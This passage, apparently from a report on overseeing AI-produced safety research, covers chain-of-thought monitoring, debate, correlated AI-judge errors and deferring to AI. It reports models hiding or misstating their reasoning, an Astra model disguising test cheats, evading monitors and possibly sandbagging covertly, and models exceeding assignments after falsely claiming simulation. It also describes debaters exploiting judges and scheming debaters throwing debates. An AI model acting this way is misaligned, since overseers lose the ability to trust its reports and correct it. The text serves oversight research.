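The exact percentages depend on the method. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a similar test and found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

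Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the question swaps the two rivers, and give a plausible argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

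The absence of a hint from a model's stated reasoning doesn't prove concealment, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model's internal computation is highly parallel, so any description of it in words must leave things out. Apparent unfaithfulness may be an incomplete explanation, much as a person explaining her choice of restaurant might forget the advertisement that brought it to mind. The omission is still a problem for an overseer if it is the factor she needs to know about.

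The hints were also easy to use, since a model can copy an answer without much reasoning. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared simple hints with hints that required a calculation. Across 11 models, models followed the simple hints without mentioning them much more often than a baseline rate, but did so with the complex hints at close to that rate. This fits the idea that reasoning is harder to hide when a model has to work through it, but it isn't strong evidence, because models that hardly used the complex hints had little to hide.

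### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

Korbak and colleagues base that idea on the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the token the model writes, which it then reads in at the bottom of the stack.

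Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer can carry out one step of a calculation. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each depends on the result of the one before, the model needs at least ten passes through its layers. It has to write something down between passes, at least nine times in all. On a sufficiently hard task, some of the reasoning must therefore go through the text.

Korbak and colleagues expect that people can usually read a model's written reasoning, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish tasks that require a model to reason in writing from tasks on which it only tends to do so. That tendency can help a monitor, but a model could lose it or learn to suppress it.

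By this argument, if the worst things an AI could do require long planning, overseers have a chance to read the plan. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on such monitoring. They would need to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that the chain of thought will stay monitorable or that another model can translate it into a monitorable form.

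The argument is stronger for a cyberattack than for a misleading safety report. An honest report already requires a lot of written reasoning about statistics and experiments. To mislead its readers, the model may only need to choose the more reassuring of two defensible estimates a few times. That may take too little reasoning to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning even on a hard task.

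They also list changes that could make the argument fail. With much more reinforcement learning, models might drift away from ordinary language, since the training rewards only their answers. New architectures might let models do long calculations internally. A model that detects it is being monitored might leave out any reasoning it doesn't need to write down and disguise the rest. Companies might also start rewarding the chain of thought itself.

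### Rewarding good-looking reasoning

A company that finds an alarming chain of thought will be tempted to penalize such reasoning in training. But the model can avoid the penalty either by losing the bad intention or by no longer writing it down, and training rewards both equally.

In the earlier example, an overseer still gave a model a 5.3% chance of scheming after it had completed 100 proxy tasks without a failure. Suppose a scheming model would reveal its aim in 90% of its chains of thought, and an honest model would never appear to have such an aim. If the overseer reads one chain of thought and finds nothing wrong, the probability of scheming falls to

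(0.053 × 0.1) / (0.053 × 0.1 + 0.947) ≈ 0.6%.

No number of successful proxy tasks could have given her this evidence. Now suppose training has taught scheming models to write only innocent-looking reasoning. The 0.1 in the formula becomes 1, and the probability stays at 5.3%. She reads the same text in both cases, so she cannot tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how the company trained the model.

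OpenAI tries to keep the automated graders that score its models during reinforcement learning from seeing the chain of thought. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning. But graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the incidents, and OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid such grading. The company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

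Training can also put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues note that the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may make its reasoning more pleasing too. Researchers may also use the chain of thought to find cheats and then fix the training tasks that allowed them. After several rounds, the remaining cheats will tend to be those the chain of thought did not reveal.

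This creates a conflict with process-based supervision. An overseer who approves each step, as in MONA, rewards whatever looks good to her. If she also approves or rejects the private reasoning behind the steps, she makes that reasoning less useful as separate evidence. She can reduce the conflict by judging only the model's actions and the work it submits. Korbak and colleagues do not think developers should always protect the chain of thought, because rewarding better reasoning might make models much safer.

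### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not seem to affect their monitorability much. Less than nine months later, it reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI attributed this mostly to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed.

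When Astra reasoned for longer, most of the difference disappeared. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often called it a way round the rules.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that make a chain of thought less trustworthy:

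| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about what its chain of thought should look like (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Same ability (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without a chain of thought (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model that can change its written reasoning on request might also change it to suit a monitor. The time horizon is an estimate of how long a maths problem can be before the model's success rate without written reasoning falls to half. This horizon has risen, so more tasks are now easy enough to do without written reasoning, which weakens the argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

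OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read only its chain of thought, usually when researchers told it to. Monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all of the sabotage in most tests. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried it covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A misleading safety report is more like underperformance than sabotage, because the model takes no forbidden action that a monitor could notice. Researchers also use the chain of thought to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, so the decline makes those measurements less reliable.

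In a more encouraging test, OpenAI gave Astra hard maths problems to solve secretly while it worked on code. Astra needed to write out its reasoning to solve them, and a monitor that could see all its writing and actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. It also stressed that most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

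The cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this explains all of the decline, because it is much larger than earlier trends suggested. He also points to a March 2026 OpenAI paper, which found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning. Astra's control instead increased during such training.

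Astra does have a new architectural feature that passes information through some layers more than once before producing a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example used its whole stack three times per token, it could do 300 steps before writing anything down, and would need to write only three times during the calculation instead of nine. Astra reportedly makes only limited use of this technique. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. But if Korbak is right about the cause, avoiding such architectures would not stop the decline.

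Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". One reason he gives is that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.

A company can still learn more from the chain of thought than it would by default. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" These questions improved detection, mostly because of what the models wrote before replying rather than the replies themselves. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A company could therefore have a smaller model write its safety report and accept the extra computation, if that model is capable of the analysis.

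### A sincere argument can still be wrong

If a model's chain of thought is both legible and faithful, reviewers can see whether the model meant to mislead them. They may also find that it skipped a test or guessed a number that its report presents as a measurement. If they find no such problems, they know the model reached its conclusion for the reasons it gave, but those reasons may still be bad.

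In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the flow of heat out of the Earth to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 400 million years old. He published his reasoning, and other physicists could follow it. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Thomson's estimate was too low because he assumed that heat moves through the planet's interior only by conduction, as it would through a solid ball. Reading his private notes would have confirmed that he meant what he wrote, but not revealed the mistake.

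A false premise may also suit the model's goal. Pachocki warns that a model trained hard to achieve difficult goals can learn motivated reasoning, in which it adjusts acceptable-looking thoughts until they permit what it needs to do. The AI Security Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then gone beyond their assignments. A monitor looking for malice might find none in such reasoning. Investigators could later establish that those systems were real, but reviewers of a safety report may be unable to check its central premise, and so unable to tell whether an error in it was honest or motivated.

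Evidence from inside the model could help with some of this. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it works, and researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Young cites work suggesting that activations can contain information, missing from the chain of thought, about whether an answer is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI still described activation monitoring as something it was investigating, and Pachocki hoped to combine it with reading the chain of thought. A probe might catch an intention that a model never writes down, which would make up for some of the lost monitorability. But researchers have to train and test a probe on cases where they know the truth, so using it on an uncheckable report means assuming, as with any other proxy task, that it will work there too. Even a perfect lie detector would miss the model's honest mistakes.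 A probe for correctness would be more useful, but if it learned from answers that people had marked as correct, it might repeat their mistakes.

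## Using AI systems to judge other AI systems

An overseer who cannot check a model's report or the reasoning behind it can use another AI system to judge whether the report is right. Companies already do something similar in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains one model on another model's ratings. But the overseer cannot check the judge's output either, so she needs some reason to trust it.

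A person who can't check an AI's report might use an older, weaker model to judge it. She may trust the older model more because people have used it for longer, or because it seems incapable of sophisticated deception. She doesn't have to understand the report, but she does have to judge whether the older model is honest and whether it can catch a more capable model's mistakes.

Another company's leading model, or a second copy of the model that wrote the report, would have less trouble following it. But the overseer has no more reason to trust this second model than the first. She has to judge whether the two would make the same mistakes or cover for each other, and decide which to believe when they disagree.

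A human overseer could also have two AI systems argue against each other in front of her. As long as each is trying to win, she doesn't have to trust either of them, but she must be able to settle the point that their disagreement finally depends on.

### How a debate narrows a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out rules for a debate between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's loss is the other's win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The purpose is to train systems to answer honestly, and a trained system can answer questions without a debate.

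Irving and colleagues explain the method with prime numbers. Suppose a judge can tell whether any single number is prime but has no time to count the primes up to 1,000, of which there are 168. One system, Alice, claims there are 169, and the other, Bob, disputes it.

1. Alice splits the claim into 95 primes up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. The judge checks only that 95 + 74 = 169.
2. Bob points to the upper half, which really contains 73.
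3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again points to the part with the wrong count.
4. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime, and that decides the debate.

A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits. If Alice had said 168, Bob could not have won, because she could have given the correct count for every part he challenged.

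*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AI systems could work for software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. They trace the function step by step, narrowing their disagreement to how a library behaves and then to which version of that library is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

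Debate can in theory settle far harder questions than checking a single answer can. Let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge, and q the question. Alice can win a debate if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), Alice has an answer (x₂), and so on until H accepts. With only the opening statement, this is the class NP, whose answers come with a certificate. Irving and colleagues prove that if the debate can be longer for longer questions, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

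*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should put learning at their centre. The proof assumes perfect play, while real systems play only as well as they have been trained to, so it does not show that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, a conclusion the paper calls tempting. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem only as an analogy. They said that debate's usefulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that experiments would have to show where this holds.

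Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. With six pixels and no debate, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two systems argued for different digits by revealing pixels, it identified 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and the researchers stress that debate works only if the evidence it reveals cannot be faked. They give the example of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

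### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count them. A dishonest debater can prevent this kind of check by splitting an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to solve. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose unplanned in Beth Barnes's earlier debate experiments.

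Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and even Alice doesn't know which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can examine only ten steps, so he has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If he misses it, the judge cannot distinguish Alice's argument from a correct one.

An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, deals with this by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win without enormous computation, but debate loses much of its appeal. In the software example, the programmer would have to document every piece of the code so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

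Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the debaters' roles. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

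In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob could give every step a 99.9% probability of being correct. Alice doesn't know which step is wrong and so cannot show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. But if the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of being true, so Alice has failed to establish it.

Bob could do the same to a correct argument of that length, and Alice could gain little by showing that the probability of one step should be 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument based on many overlapping tests can be stable, because doubts about any one test have little effect on the conclusion.

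They prove that an honest prover who has a stable argument made of solvable parts can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's, even if the prover's argument is unstable. If the prover cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the overseer misses a correct answer but does not accept a false one.

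That is the right way round for a safety decision, but the guarantee also depends on human judgement giving correct answers to small questions and on training bringing both systems close to their best strategies. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the six authors found and corrected it.

The assumption about human judgement is the most likely to fail for a safety report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some small questions will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the model a company wants to deploy. Experts may disagree about that question however narrowly it is worded. Bowkis and colleagues also find that existing methods cannot properly recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated, which is a problem when combining many research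 results into one safety estimate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error with two rates: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. If each is 5%, a false claim passes one check at most about 10% of the time. Somebody has to supply both rates for each use, and nobody has measured them for a new kind of safety argument.

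### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text that the judge could not read in full, and they could quote passages as evidence. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the judges' errors in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

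These results may overstate how well debate works, because a consultant who must argue for a wrong answer is an unusually bad adviser, and because the quotations gave judges facts they did not have. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of earlier work that when judges could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently produce better results than letting the judges answer alone. An overseer reading a safety report is often closer to that situation, since she may have all the data and still be unable to tell what they imply.

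Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, in a study with 507 human judgments. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical developments and wrote pairs of claims about each, one true and one false. Participants picked the claim they believed. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the claims, in three turns of up to 100 words, and picked again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

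| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI consultant, whom they could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The first improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028) and shows that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. But the judges ended up only slightly better than chance (50%), and they had more room to improve because they started below the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the experiment provides no real evidence of it.

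Groups using weighted voting achieved the best human result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A company's overseers would know more than these participants and have longer to think, but they would face harder questions and perhaps systems that had practised persuading them.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

People are too slow to judge every debate in a training run, so weaker AI systems would need to judge at least some of them. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the human judges with AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did no better as a group after debates, whatever their size.

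Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason why results differ so much. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was right. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

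In three of five model pairings, adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked the solutions much less often after seeing the critique, and tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than test it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

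Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a judge, though they warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The test is practical for code because running the program shows which model was right. For a safety report, nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge, so the company would have to assume that a result from programming problems also applies to safety reports.

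A company can also use debates to train the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking when two systems debate in front of a weaker judge that does not change during training. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate in mathematics and learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Competition between the debaters will not remove a consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident arguments.

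*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that debate training has made a system honest. Elasky and colleagues note that, besides an accurate judge, the argument requires training that converges, debaters that explore enough strategies, and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments. A scheming model could also deliberately lose a debate against a copy of itself, in which case neither debater would be trying to expose the lie to the judge.

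### Wider gaps between judge and judged

A weaker judge has to cope with whatever gap in ability separates it from the system it judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of this gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If a guard has rating E_G and an attacker has rating E_H, the guard's chance of winning is

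1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 time in 11. But general ability may not translate directly into skill at oversight, so the researchers gave each model separate ratings for guarding and attacking in four games. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. From the trends, they estimated how often a guard would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general ability.

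| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's result is weaker than it looks because guessing would give 50%. Success generally fell as the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees widened. These figures are for the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

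Small steps can help because each guard faces an easier opponent, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that extra steps help when guards gain more from added ability than attackers do. When attackers have the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

A company that uses each model to approve the next is building such a chain. Engels and colleagues calculate the chain's probability of success by assuming that its steps are independent, but acknowledge that they may not be. For example, if a judge wrongly approves a deceptive successor, it becomes the next judge, and later checks offer little protection.

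The percentages deserve little weight because the researchers told the models to be deceptive and, in the wargames, another AI decided whether the attacker had escaped. In the programming game, more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often but did not hide them better. The trend is more credible than any single figure, and the games do not support the idea that a trusted model can judge a much stronger one merely because it is trusted.

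### How alike the models' mistakes are

Using a judge about as capable as the model it evaluates avoids the gap in ability but makes shared mistakes a bigger worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

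Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree a lot anyway. A simple version of their measure is

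(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers they choose and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the measure rose with accuracy.

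The two studies are not fully independent because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Multiple-choice questions also differ from long reports. Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. On some of them, every model gave the same answer.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted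 for the models' accuracy.

Kim and colleagues explain how an AI judge can misrate other models without any favouritism. A judge approves a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates weaker models that share its errors. It also rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong, so it underrates models better than itself. An older model judging a newer one could make both mistakes.

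A majority vote among AI models does not reliably find the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer. The researchers could identify the best model because they had an answer key.

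### Why a third judge adds so little

Suppose three AI judges examine a safety report, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious error. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 30% of each judge's misses are common-cause errors, which all the judges make together because they share a blind spot. The chance that all three miss the error is then at least 3%.

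For k judges who each miss a share q of errors, with a fraction s of those misses common to all, the chance that everyone misses an error is

sq + (1 − sq) × [(1 − s)q / (1 − sq)]^k.

Only the second term shrinks as the overseer adds judges. With q = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the results are:

| Number of judges | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
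| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0002% |

Goldman's ratio for a second expert's agreement measures how strongly each approval supports the conclusion that a report is sound. The calculation here assumes that the judges always approve a sound report. The first approval multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 10. If the judges were independent, each further approval would do the same. With shared misses, the second approval multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and the third by only 1.15.

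If the overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious error, three approvals should lower her estimate to about 0.75%. If she wrongly treats the judges as independent, her estimate will be 0.025%, which is too low by a factor of 30. The three approvals still reduce the chance of error a great deal, though most of the reduction comes from the first one.

### Making judges less alike

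An overseer who already has three judges gains more by making them less alike than by adding more judges. If the three shared only 10% of their misses, together they would miss about 1.1% of errors instead of 3%.

Using judges from different developers is the easiest way to reduce shared errors, but it may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Most of the agreement remained when the companies differed. Goel and colleagues add that using a different architecture may not be enough either.

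Different training data might do more to prevent shared errors, but companies train on much of the same public writing. Bowkis and colleagues also trace shared errors to the biases of the people who rate models' answers, and to the assumptions and methods that researchers have in common. A judge trained from scratch by another company could still learn from raters who overlook the same things.

Differences between judges can change how they deliberate. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI models, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

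The overseer can also give the judges different tasks. One could read the report, while another receives only the raw data and writes its own analysis. A third could search for a situation in which the new model does serious harm. These judges might still share blind spots, but the report would be less likely to lead them all into the same mistake. A person may also be able to check any harmful case the third judge finds.

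An overseer could estimate how often her AI judges all miss the same error by planting errors in reports and counting how many get past every judge. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger exercise in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. These tests would reveal some shared weaknesses, but they would include only errors that somebody thought to plant. People may have the same worst blind spot as the judges, and so may not think to test for it.

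When nobody can check any of the AI judges, an overseer can learn more from their disagreement than from their agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 8% of reports, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 8%, and at least one judge must have an error rate of 4% or more. If they agree on every report, their verdicts alone don't limit how often both could be wrong.

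## Handing decisions over to AI systems

An overseer can defer to an AI judge on one report and leave everything else to people, or defer to AI systems on a whole field of work. For example, a company might let AI systems run its safety research and decide whether the next model is safe, then let that model do the same for its successor.

A company can hand decisions over to AI agents without intending to. Suppose its agents finish 5,000 research tasks a day, and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours a day, or full-time work for 104 people. Five reviewers could look at about 5% of the tasks. Even if they signed off on everything, the company would be deferring to its agents on the other 95%.

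### The case for deferring

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described near-complete deference to AI as one of the main strategies for handling AI risks. Under this strategy, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning more capable successors. They would also make strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as another company's misaligned AI or terrorists who misuse AI. People could still correct the systems or shut them down, and would decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

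Greenblatt expects that avoiding deference to AI systems will become uncompetitive. As the systems improve, human work becomes the slow part of every project, so a company that waits for people to check everything will fall behind companies that don't. He also thinks control measures, which limit what an AI can do whether or not its outputs are right, will stop working once systems are capable enough.

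He thinks deferring to AI systems in a rush poses huge risks, and he would much prefer to buy more time. If nobody can buy time, he considers deference probably the best strategy available, but he doesn't argue for this or claim that deferring is safe. The argument from competition is a good reason to expect companies to defer, but it doesn't show that their systems will deserve deference.

Whether to hand a decision to an AI system also depends on who would otherwise make it. People make mistakes, leak secrets and cut corners too, so the system only has to be more capable and more trustworthy than the people it would replace. This is a lower standard than perfection, but it is hard to show that a model with no track record meets it. Good conduct in one job doesn't guarantee good decisions in another. For example, an accountant who really is honest could still ruin a hospital by managing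 it badly.

### Why a weaker system might be safer

Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, which is roughly the level of the best human experts. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee in training. They would also do less damage if somebody stole them, and a company that wrongly trusted them would have a better chance of recovering.

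A more capable system would work faster, but he doubts that this matters much, because people would need months to prepare for the handover anyway. If the preparation takes three months and the work that follows would take people two years, a system 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in about five weeks, for a total of about 4.2 months. A system 500 times as fast would finish it in a day and a half, for a total of just over 3 months.

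This depends on how much work there is. If the work would take people 20 years, the totals become 15 months and about 3.5 months, which is a large difference in a race. Greenblatt answers that the slower system can itself study whether to hand over to a faster one, and can do so for far longer than people could.

The plan also needs a period in which systems are capable enough to trust with the work but not yet vastly more capable than people. Such a period may not exist. Some of the work is in fields with very little data, so it might require an AI that learns from few examples as well as the best human experts do. An AI that learned this efficiently could train on much more material than anyone sees in a lifetime and quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt guesses that deference does not require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

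### Systems that improve their successors

The first system does not have to be perfect if it makes later ones better. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", where a system is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. Small flaws would then shrink from one generation to the next. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he does not know how hard it is to reach.

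Staying there takes effort that a company could otherwise spend making its models more capable. Greenblatt calls the ratio between the two kinds of effort a tax. If a new level of capability takes ten months of research and keeping the new system trustworthy takes another three, the tax is 30%. The company would then need a three-month lead over a rival that worked at the same speed but skipped the extra research. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be anything from negligible to 1,000%. He guesses that after a good start, and with about a month's lead, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. He puts a question mark after that number, and no experiment supports it.

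Greenblatt suggests that the first system should have judgement as good as that of the best human experts on AI safety. Those experts disagree strongly, but he thinks any of several thoughtful people with very different views would be good enough. He thinks experiments can settle many of their disagreements and there will be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once, so imperfect judgement might only make the work about five times slower. This is plausible for disagreements that a safe experiment can settle. But if experts disagree about whether a new model would try to seize power, a system that takes the wrong side could deploy the model before any evidence corrects the mistake.

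Greenblatt himself points out the largest gap in the case. As in his proposals for testing, he assumes that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently in tests, and that nobody has tampered with the systems' training or hijacked them. He says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. Even if people could rule out scheming in the first system, the AI systems would have to rule it out again in every successor after the handover.

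### Automating the checkable research first

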